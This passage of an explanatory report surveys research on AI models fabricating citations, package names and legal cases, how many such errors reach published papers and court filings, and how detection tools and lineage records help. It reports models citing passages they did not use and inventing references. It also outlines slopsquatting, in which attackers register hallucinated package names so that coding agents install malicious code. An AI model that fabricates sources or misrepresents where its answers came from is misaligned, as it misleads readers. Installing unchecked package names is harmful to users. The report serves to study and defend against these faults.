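where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens. Nothing in this product tests whether the paper exists. If a record appeared thousands of times in the training data, its own next word is nearly always the likeliest, so the model reproduces the record. If it appeared only a few times, similar records also influence the next word, and the model can begin with one paper's authors and continue with another's title. Identifiers are especially hard because their digits don't follow from the title.

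Niimi's results fit this account. Of 100 computer-science references from GPT-4.1, 15 were entirely correct, 68 named a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 named no real paper. Niimi used each paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its record appeared in training. The model's references were consistently nearly perfect only for papers with more than about 1,200 citations. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), an analysis of 8,829 generated references, also links factual recall to model size and how common the topic is.

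Models sometimes get even very widely cited papers wrong. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote two such papers with nearly the same title, "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks". GPT-4.1 combined the two into a 2023 review that none of these researchers wrote.

A model may have no general internal signal that it is inventing a reference. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of error in the open model Qwen2.5-32B by training simple classifiers on its internal activity to separate correct details from wrong ones. The classifiers scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the kind of detail they were trained on, such as author names, but close to chance on other kinds (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model therefore carries some information about its errors, but that information seems specific to each kind of detail. The study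 covers one older model, and a detectable signal isn't necessarily one that the model can use to decide when to search.

### A missing work, wrong details or the wrong support

A reference can name a work that does not exist, as in Niimi's example, which a catalogue search can reveal. It can also name a real work but give the wrong authors, year or identifier, which a comparison with the record can reveal. Or every detail can be right but the work doesn't support the claim, which a reader can discover only by reading the work.

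Topaz and colleagues measured the first two faults in 26 models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models, without web search, to supply it. The title matched no paper in four large indexes in 55.4% of 24,518 responses, and in 35.3% of responses from the five models released in 2026. When a model gave a real title and a working identifier, the author list was right only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually named the first author correctly and invented the others. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was itself a fabrication in a published paper, so these passages may be harder than average.

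A model can also decline to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 52.1% of its responses, explaining that it could not supply reliable details, and it had the lowest overall fabrication rate, at 10.2%. But 21.3% of the references it did supply were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Declining reduced the number of false references without making the remaining ones unusually reliable.

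*Cited but Unused* (2026) examines references that don't support the claim. The researchers replaced a fact in every passage that contained it, then gave the passages to small open models. A model that still gave the original fact was answering from its training. The four larger models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, did this 199 times, and in 187 of those cases (94%) they cited one of the passages, even though none contained the original fact. They cited about as often when they had used the passages, so readers couldn't tell from a citation where the answer came from.

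### What changes when the model can search

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three models with web search switched on. For each of 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, they gave the models the title and first author, or both authors if there were two, and asked for the full reference in BibTeX, a common text format for bibliographies. They compared up to nine fields per entry with catalogue records and accepted details from either the preprint or the published version.

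Overall, 83.6% of fields were correct, but only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. The share of correct fields depended heavily on the paper:

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, 2010–2022 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 82.0% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% | 65.0% |

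Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely on their training even when they search, based on the drop of 27.7 percentage points between popular and recent papers. The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, and GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources, so a failure to search can't explain the errors. A page range from Gemini 3 Flash also looks half-remembered. It had the correct number of pages but gave 539–547 for a well-known paper that occupies pages 548–556.

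The conclusion is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because the companies don't reveal whether a model copied a field from a web page or produced it some other way. Popular papers also have more web pages with complete details, which would make copying easier. Gemini's drop was only 9.7 points, compared with 38.7 for Claude, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the search system.

An experiment by Stefan Szeider, described by Rao and Callison-Burch, provides better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find 104 computer-science papers in a bibliographic database. When the model wrote out the entries itself after looking them up, it left out the DOI, volume and pages 36.5% of the time. When the database exported the entries directly, 82.7% were perfect, compared with 28.2% for web search alone. Even after a lookup, the model generates the reference itself, much as models in DELEGATE-52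 regenerated whole documents, so it can introduce errors that were not in the record.

With search on, the models invented values for only 1.8% of all fields. The other errors were missing fields (10.1%), partly correct values (3.5%) and values from another work or version (1.0%). The invention rate isn't directly comparable with the 55.4% in Topaz and colleagues' test, because the models there had to think of a suitable paper, while here they received its title.

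### Why half the entries were perfect

The average entry had about 8.3 fields that the researchers could check. If every field had an independent 83.6% chance of being right, the share of perfect entries would be

0.836^8.3 ≈ 23%.

The actual share was 50.9%, so errors must cluster in certain entries. This is partly because some papers are harder than others. But repeating the calculation separately for popular, little-cited and recent papers gives an average of about 30%, still well below 50.9%.

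Errors in an entry also tend to occur together. When the year was wrong, the journal or conference was wrong 87% of the time. One cause is that the model returns a different paper. When asked for a 2016 study by Yamashita on where cancer returns after radical nephroureterectomy (the removal of a kidney and its ureter), GPT-5 gave the title, journal and DOI of another 2016 paper by the same first author on the same operation. The entry looked correct because its details were consistent with each other.

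Such swaps are too rare to explain most of the clustering. The researchers found that only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries took three or more fields from other works. Another 895 had one or two errors, and the remaining 463 had at least three errors without being swaps. Since most errors were missing fields, the model probably left out several details at once in many of those 463 entries.

### Fetching the record by its identifier

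Rao and Callison-Burch's remedy uses a small program, clibib, to get the record from the catalogue. In the version that worked best:

1. The model searches the web and writes an entry as before.
2. clibib sends the paper's web address or DOI to a service that returns the catalogue record. If it has neither, it searches by title. No language model takes part in this step.
3. The program checks that the title of the record resembles that of the paper. It divides the number of words the titles share by the number of different words in both, ignoring common ones, and rejects the record if the result is below 0.3. The two titles in the Yamashita case share 2 of 11 words, a score of 0.18, so this check would tell them apart.
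4. The model receives its own entry and the record, without any search tools. If the titles match, it must use the record's values, and keep its own only where the record has a gap.

This raised the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. Of the fields that had been correct before, 0.8% became wrong.

In a one-stage version, the model could search the web and call clibib while writing the entry. It had to find the identifier, look up the record and produce the final reference in one process. The share of correct fields was:

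| Method | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 81.4% | 80.4% | 88.9% |
| One stage | 86.7% | 84.0% | not tested |
| Two stages | 92.5% | 87.2% | 94.9% |

The one-stage version also made 4.8% of the previously correct fields wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to the two-stage version's simpler task, in which the model only compares two entries instead of searching and revising at the same time. That probably helps, but the comparison wasn't equal, because clibib received the address or DOI from the benchmark's own data in the two-stage version, while the model had to find it in the one-stage version. If the model chose the wrong paper, clibib returned an accurate record of that paper. With two stages, GPT-5 corrected 57.1% of the values it had taken from other works, compared with only 15.1% with one stage, as one would expect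 if having the right identifier mattered.

The one-stage version also rewrote every entry from scratch, so some of the 4.8% may be ordinary variation between runs. Claude also filled in fewer of its missing fields in two stages (32.2%) than in one (42.6%).

A researcher who has the DOI doesn't need a model to revise the entry, because a program can insert the record directly. The model is more useful for working out which paper somebody means. The catalogue also has gaps. In the one-stage test, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, and the figure was higher for recent papers, which models also get wrong most often.

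### Research agents and web addresses

Research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports, usually cite web addresses. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the addresses cited by ten systems from 2024 and 2025. It classed an address that did not work as stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had a copy, and as hallucinated if it did not. The archive is incomplete, so some pages classed as hallucinated may once have existed.

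Between 3.0% and 13.3% of addresses were hallucinated by this definition. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate. It cited 113 addresses per question, so about 15 in each report were hallucinated. OpenAI's research agent hallucinated only 3.5% of its addresses, but another 6.6% were stale. A fresher search index would help with stale addresses but not with hallucinated ones, which the agent wrote without having retrieved them.

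The researchers then gave three models a tool that tests addresses, so they could replace the bad ones before finishing. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% with GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the tool could not classify about a fifth of the final addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

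Newer models have replaced all of these and may have lower rates. A dead link will still be hard to interpret because, as *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out, the agent may have invented the page, its owner may have deleted it, or the site may have shown the agent something different.

### Invented software packages

Programmers reuse existing code by installing packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A coding agent installs a package by running a command that contains the package's name. That name is a reference, and models sometimes invent it. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026) describes the invented name "react-codeshift" as a combination of the names of two real tools, react-codemod and jscodeshift.

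Installing an invented package normally fails, and the agent can then look for the right name. But almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can ask models programming questions, collect the package names they invent, and upload harmful code under those names. The next agent to install one of these packages gets the attacker's code instead of an error message. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Checking a package name once is not enough, because an attacker can register an unused name after the check.

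The newest measurements are in the November 2026 version of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Churilov asked each of five models about 40,000 programming questions and checked every package name in the answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time, and 2.2% to 3.4% of responses contained at least one invented name. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models 21.7%. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new test, invented 4.8%, so most of the progress has been in open models.

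Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher rates, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for use inside a program. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) notes that programmers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. This difference probably also helps to explain why models make such mistakes, since tutorials often use the informal name. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models.

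So far, few people seem to have registered these names. Of 2,282 invented names, people registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

Churilov tested models that answered without looking anything up. An agent that reads a package's documentation first may do better, but agents can also install a harmful package before anyone has looked at its name. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) describes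 two similar cases in which attackers registered invented web addresses resembling those of a postal service and a bank.

Checking that a package exists before installing it, which is the usual advice, fails once somebody has registered the invented name, even if they meant no harm. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a research paper had given as examples of model inventions and found all four on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats plain-text tables and was last updated in 2012. The right one is `tabula-py`. An agent is safer taking the installation command from the project's documentation, provided that it finds the project's real website and doesn't invent that address too.

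## How many fabricated references get through, and who catches them?

In the tests described so far, researchers asked models for references and counted the false ones. Published papers should contain far fewer, because authors can delete references they can't find, and moderators, reviewers and editors can object to others. Two large audits in 2026 tried to count the fabricated references that got through. Both found a steep rise from mid-2024, but one audit's rate per reference was about 70 times the other's.

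### Two ways of counting

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most came from three preprint sites, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The rest came from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

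1. A program extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1% of them.
2. A small model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. The researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if it had a clear record there, or if several papers had cited it.

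Some references failed all three steps even in 2020, usually because the text was garbled or the catalogues didn't cover the work. The share of failures was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so the researchers treated it as the normal error rate and counted only the excess:

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models.

If 0.5% of references were unmatched before and 0.8% are now, the estimate is that 0.3% of references are fabricated. The method can't identify which ones.

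The estimated share of fabricated references in August 2025 was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Together, that is about 12,700 fabricated references in that month. The data end there, so the total of 146,932 for 2025 depends on the trend having continued to December.

The second audit, a 2026 letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, looked for individual false references in PubMed Central's open-access articles. Of 125.6 million references, the team checked the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed number. They counted a reference as fabricated if the identifier's record didn't match it and its title was missing from PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team used a model to help screen out false alarms and checked results by hand. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares this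 method with Zhao and colleagues'.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to a news release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of them works. The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. It reached one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, as reported in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

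The steep rise began about 18 months after ChatGPT became available. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the 100 to 200 days it takes to publish a paper, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. But Zhao and colleagues found the same delay in preprints, which appear much sooner. They suggest that the rise came with AI search and research assistants, which made it easier to produce whole lists of references.

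### Why the two rates differ

Topaz and colleagues' totals imply that one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' August figures imply one in about 325. The gap shrinks when the comparison is restricted to the same archive and a similar period:

| Comparison | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four collections in August 2025, against the whole Lancet audit | 0.31% | 0.0042% | 74 |
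| PubMed Central only | 0.27% | 0.0042% | 65 |
| PubMed Central only, with the Lancet rate from the end of 2025 | 0.27% | 0.013% | 21 |

The choice of collections explains little of the difference between the two estimates, because nearly two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' estimate comes from PubMed Central. More of it comes from the period covered, since the Lancet average includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare. By the end of 2025, according to The Decoder, the Lancet audit was finding 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is 0.013% of references. The estimates still differ by a factor of about 21, which must come mostly from the methods.

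The Lancet audit probably missed many fabricated references. It skipped the 23% of references that had no identifier, and invented works often have none. If all the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central were in that group, they would make up about 1.2% of it, which is lower than Zhao and colleagues' rate for SSRN. Topaz and colleagues also estimated how many of their flagged references were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they had missed, as Practical Neurology notes.

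Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high. They count the whole increase in unmatched titles since 2022 as fabrication, but researchers may also be citing more reports, software and new preprints that catalogues don't yet cover. The excess is a fraction of a percent, so a small change in citation habits would matter. But Zhao's team also found more unmatched references in arXiv subfields where abstracts had more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern among individual papers. This is good evidence that models are involved, although fast-moving subfields might both use more AI and cite more new work.

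Their method checks only titles, so it misses a common kind of false reference, in which a real title is listed with invented authors. The Lancet audit misses these too, so both counts leave out many false references.

### What checking by hand found

Smaller audits, in which people examined each suspicious reference, help show which estimate is closer. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. A program flagged references whose titles it couldn't find, and the researchers then searched for those works by hand. They found 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%) with at least one fabricated reference. At EMNLP, the last of the three conferences in 2025, the share was 3.7%.

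They stopped checking a paper once they found a false reference, so their count gives only a minimum rate per reference, about 0.06% for 2025. Even this minimum is more than four times the Lancet audit's rate at the end of that year.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) checked every reference in 50 survey papers about language models, posted on arXiv between September 2025 and January 2026. Of 9,012 references to scholarly works, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 0.25%. This rate is below Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv as a whole, but the interval is too narrow, because it treats references as independent and 11 of the 13 fabricated ones were in two papers. Without those two papers, the rate would be about 0.02%, and one more paper like them would raise it considerably.

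Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked for fabricated references in computing education papers in *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a conference in February 2027. They selected 464 suspicious references from the 113,588 in papers published since 2021 and searched for each by hand. They found 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

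Of those 30 references, 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least some invented authors. One had the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation but credited it to three well-known researchers who hadn't written it. Anyone checking only whether the title existed would have accepted all 17.

These results suggest that the Lancet figure is far too low as an estimate of all fabricated references. They can't confirm Zhao and colleagues' figure for medicine, since all three audits come from computing, where people use AI heavily.

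When a paper contains false references, they usually make up a small part of its list. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The paper in which İlter found the most fabricated references had seven out of 336. But in one urology paper from the Lancet audit, 18 of 30 references were false.

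### Who lets them through

Authors have the first chance to catch a false reference. Zhao and colleagues found that false references were more likely to survive in papers by one person or a small team, and in papers whose last author had published little before. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors in a matched comparison group. New researchers know less of the work in their field, so an unfamiliar title is less likely to make them suspicious. Researchers wrongly credited in a false reference could object, but they rarely have reason to know it exists.

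arXiv's moderators check whether a submission is suitable for the site, but they don't systematically check its references. From 30,981 rejected manuscripts, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of fabricated references in submissions got past moderation. The other 21.2% were in manuscripts that moderators rejected, often perhaps because of other faults.

Peer review removed few fabricated references. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. That figure covers only preprints that journals accepted, not any that reviewers rejected outright. It could also be somewhat too high if some of the unmatched references were real works that editors had no reason to remove. Because the 78.8% comes from arXiv and the 85.3% from bioRxiv, multiplying them doesn't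 give the chance of a fabricated reference getting through both stages.

A journal's standing offers limited protection against fabricated references. Rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and higher in the bottom tenth, but they showed no steady trend in between, ranging from 0.11% to 0.24%.

Sakai and colleagues explain why reviewers miss so many fabricated references. About two-thirds of the affected conference papers had only one or two flagged references out of a typical 39. A reviewer would have to know the cited topic well to notice one, and reviewers often have several papers to read in a few weeks.

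Correction after publication is even rarer. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz and colleagues did their audit. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, according to The Decoder, and doctors often rely on reviews when they write treatment guidelines.

### How a false entry comes to look real

Google Scholar creates some of its entries from the reference lists of other papers. If an author cites a paper that doesn't exist, Google Scholar can create an entry for it. A second author who searches for the title finds the entry and copies it, which brings its citation count to two. Each copy makes the next author less likely to doubt that the paper exists.

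At least two papers cite "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", which Google Scholar lists as an ACL 2024 paper by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang. No such paper appeared at that conference, and Sakai and colleagues, who documented the case, found nothing with a similar title elsewhere.

Two papers may share a false reference without having copied it from each other or from a catalogue. All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 package names, so two authors could get the same invented paper from separate conversations with a model. A search entry for it would look equally convincing either way.

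Errors in references to real papers spread the same way. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both listed an OpenAI paper on safe exploration without its first author, Alex Ray. Sakai and colleagues report that hundreds of later citations of the paper contained the same wrong arXiv identifier.

The University of Eastern Finland reports that other articles had already repeated some of the false references found by the Lancet audit, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform patient care. It doesn't name them. In all four collections, Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that lead to no real publication. İlter considers it an open question how often later papers copy references that mix real and invented details, and suggests tracing such references by their unusual combinations of title and authors.

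Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title that several papers have cited, so it misses some of the false references that have spread furthest.

An agent that looks up a reference before using it can run into the same problem. Fetching the record by its identifier works when the publisher supplied the record, but an entry that a search engine built from a reference list only copies someone else's citation. Sakai and colleagues therefore advise authors to take citation details from where the paper was published, such as the ACL Anthology, the official archive for these conferences.

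### Invented cases in court

Models also invent the earlier rulings that lawyers cite to support their arguments. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in such cases. It listed about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software company. The total roughly tripled in under ten months, though judges and lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented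 cases.

Each entry in the database is a decision, which can involve many false citations. Charlotin includes cases in which a model produced false material, usually citations but sometimes other kinds of argument, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database leaves out false citations that no judge mentioned.

Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer. In the United Kingdom, a barrister's separate list reached 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in October 2026, up from two or three known cases in February 2025. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the entries involve people or companies representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings each group produced with AI.

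In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an invented case before the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report, which said the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research products that retrieve real documents.

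Penalties vary widely. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case because of an attorney's false citations and ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them.

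A lawyer gains by exposing a false case in an opponent's brief, as in the New York case, but a scientist who reports a false reference in someone else's paper usually gains nothing.

### What detection tools can do

Checking references automatically looks easy, since a work either exists or doesn't. In practice, most of the references that tools flag are real. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, after establishing by hand that 71 were sound and 33 had problems such as invented titles, wrong authors or false DOIs:

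| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Nearly a third of these references had problems, far more than in an ordinary paper. If p is the share of fabricated references, d the share of them that a tool catches, and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then the share of its warnings that are correct is

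dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

RefChecker flagged 97% of fabricated references (d = 0.97) and 51% of real ones (f = 0.51). If 0.3% of references are fabricated (p), which is close to Zhao and colleagues' overall rate, only about 0.6% of the warnings would be correct. In a batch of 1,000 references, the tool would probably catch all three fabricated ones, but it would also flag about 500 real ones.

That is probably too pessimistic, because three documents are a small sample and many of the errors came from reading PDF files. İlter's study had the same problem with PDFs. Its first version, from January 2026, reported that 17% of the references in the 50 survey papers led nowhere. But the program sometimes lost the spaces between words when it extracted text from the PDFs, so a valid DOI followed by "URL" became a single, invalid identifier. It also mistook pieces of tables for references, and it extracted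 nothing from 16 of the papers.

A reader's question led İlter to repeat the audit using the papers' original source files. None of the 939 references the first version labelled as phantoms was fabricated. Nine of the 13 false references were in papers that the first program had failed to read. İlter withdrew the 17% figure and published the correction in November 2026.

With clean text, the new program's first pass flagged only 49 of the 9,012 references as possibly fabricated, and five of those were. It classed the other eight fabricated references as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Sakai and colleagues, who flagged whole papers, had a similar share of correct flags. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, and a search by hand confirmed a fabricated reference in 295 of them (10%).

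Real works can trigger warnings because catalogues often lack theses, workshop papers and technical reports, and because authors sometimes rename a preprint after others have cited it. Catalogues also contain errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the records of the publisher ACM. The largest group, 229 references, were correct in the printed paper and garbled only in ACM's data. In one, the name Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar". A tool should also distinguish "not found" from "not checked", because a query that a catalogue refuses or fails to answer is not evidence about whether the work exists.

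Stricter checks have other weaknesses. A working identifier doesn't prove that a reference is right. One false reference in İlter's sample had the correct arXiv number for a paper called Self-Refine, but an invented author list and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. Comparing authors helps only if the tool finds the right paper first. In İlter's second pass, 67 references had a familiar title with different authors, and only four were fabricated.

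Looking only at papers with several flagged references can reduce false alarms. Among the conference papers with four or more, 77% contained a fabricated one. But this rule would have found only 59 of the 295 affected papers.

None of these checks shows whether a real work supports the claim it's cited for, and the same is true in law. The nonprofit Free Law Project, where Hicks's article appeared, offers free tools for comparing AI-written work with real court records. The tools can quickly reveal an invented case, but a person still has to judge whether a real case helps or hurts the argument.

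### What venues, arXiv and courts require

Organisers of scientific conferences have begun to reject papers over false references. The organisers of ACL 2026 issued a statement on rejecting such papers without further review. According to Badalova and Mayr, the organisers' final checks found references to non-existent works in more than 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted. Denny and colleagues report that some computing education venues now list fabricated references as grounds for immediate rejection, and that ACM's policy allows ACM to retract a paper over integrity problems caused by AI. One journal bars authors from resubmitting a paper in which it found fabricated references.

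arXiv has gone further, by threatening authors with a one-year ban for model output they haven't checked, including invented references, according to The Decoder. Denny and colleagues describe lengthy bans at arXiv as a proposal. Either way, a ban affects all of an author's work on the site, not just the faulty paper.

Courts could already punish false citations under existing rules, as they did in *Mata*. Some now explicitly require filers to check their citations. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one American state's court rules, No. SC2026-0673, which requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Under this rule, filers cannot defend a false citation by saying that a search engine supplied the case.

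Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties for scientists, because an author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar without using AI. When a paper has only a few such references, they would ask for a correction. They would rather give authors a checking tool to use before submission. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, whom Denny and colleagues cite, take a harder line, arguing that fabricated references may amount to research misconduct.

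Copying from a catalogue explains how the false reference got into the paper, but it also means the author never opened the work. Denny and colleagues' rule that authors shouldn't cite anything they haven't checked themselves applies whether the error came from a model or a catalogue. Enforcing the rule still requires people to check the references a program flags. If arXiv or a conference punished authors whenever a program failed to find a title, about nine in ten accusations would be wrong, at the rates in İlter's and Sakai and colleagues' audits.

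## What can data-lineage practice contribute?

An author who copies a false entry from Google Scholar usually leaves no sign of its source, so nobody can later list the papers that need correcting. Companies have the same problem with figures, because one sales total can end up in dozens of spreadsheets, slides and reports. To address this, data teams record where each copy came from and how it was changed, and call this record data lineage or provenance. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) uses "provenance" for an item's origin and "lineage" for its later transformations, but many people use the words interchangeably.

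### Systems of record and derived data

The first step is to name a system of record, the authoritative source, for each kind of data. In the online shop, this might be the settings file for prices and the orders database for sales. The database also records a price for every item sold, which is authoritative for what a customer paid in March but not for what a mug costs today.

Everything other than the source is derived data, which people or programs can regenerate from the source. Corrections belong at the source, because a correction made only in a derived copy disappears the next time a program regenerates that copy.

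A post on tianpan.co applies data lineage to agents, comparing an agent's memory to a database replica that has fallen behind. It proposes that each memory note carry the version number of its source record, so that a program can fetch the record again if it has changed. It also advises storing each fact in its own field, since a program can't replace one outdated fact inside a summary of six months of conversation. This is a practitioner's advice, without measurements. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more research on storing and retrieving information than on governing it or recovering from mistakes.

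### Describing where a copy came from

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards organisation W3C, provides a common vocabulary for lineage records, with three basic terms. An entity is a thing "with fixed aspects", as a summary by the metadata standards body Dublin Core puts it. A settings file that lists the mug at $12 and the same file after the change to $14 are therefore two entities, and a record can specify which of them an email's price came from. An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as running a query. An agent is responsible for an activity and can be a person, a company or a program, including an AI agent.

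OpenLineage is an open standard for collecting such records from data-processing tools. Its basic units are datasets, jobs and runs, where a run is one execution of a job. When a run starts or finishes, the tool sends a message that names the job and the datasets it read and wrote. Nobody has to enter the records by hand, but a tool that doesn't send these messages leaves a gap in them.

Database researchers also distinguish between where a value came from and why it is in a result, as *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) explains. Suppose the shop makes a mailing list of customers who ordered something in September. Each address on the list comes from the customer table, which is its where-provenance. It is on the list because of an order in the orders table, so its why-provenance includes that order too. If the customer cancels the order, the address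 is still correct but no longer belongs on the list. A record of where the address came from would not reveal this. A third type, how-provenance, describes the steps that produced the result.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, has a set of principles called BCBS 239 for how large banks combine and report risk data. Supervisors expect these banks to be able to reconcile the figures in a risk report with the data behind them.

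### Following one revenue figure

Suppose the shop wants to report its revenue for the third quarter. A script adds up September's orders, and a spreadsheet adds the result to the totals for July ($41,000) and August ($45,300). An agent reads the spreadsheet and writes a summary that compares the quarter with the previous one, when revenue was $120,000. A colleague then copies the figure from the summary into a report for investors. Each step leaves a record:

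| Item | Made from | Time | Maker and operation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September total, version 1 | September orders in the database, version 8841 | 1 October, 09:00 | Script: add up paid orders | $48,400 |
| Spreadsheet, version 12 | September total, version 1; July and August totals, version 1 | 1 October, 09:20 | Spreadsheet formula: add the three months | $134,700 |
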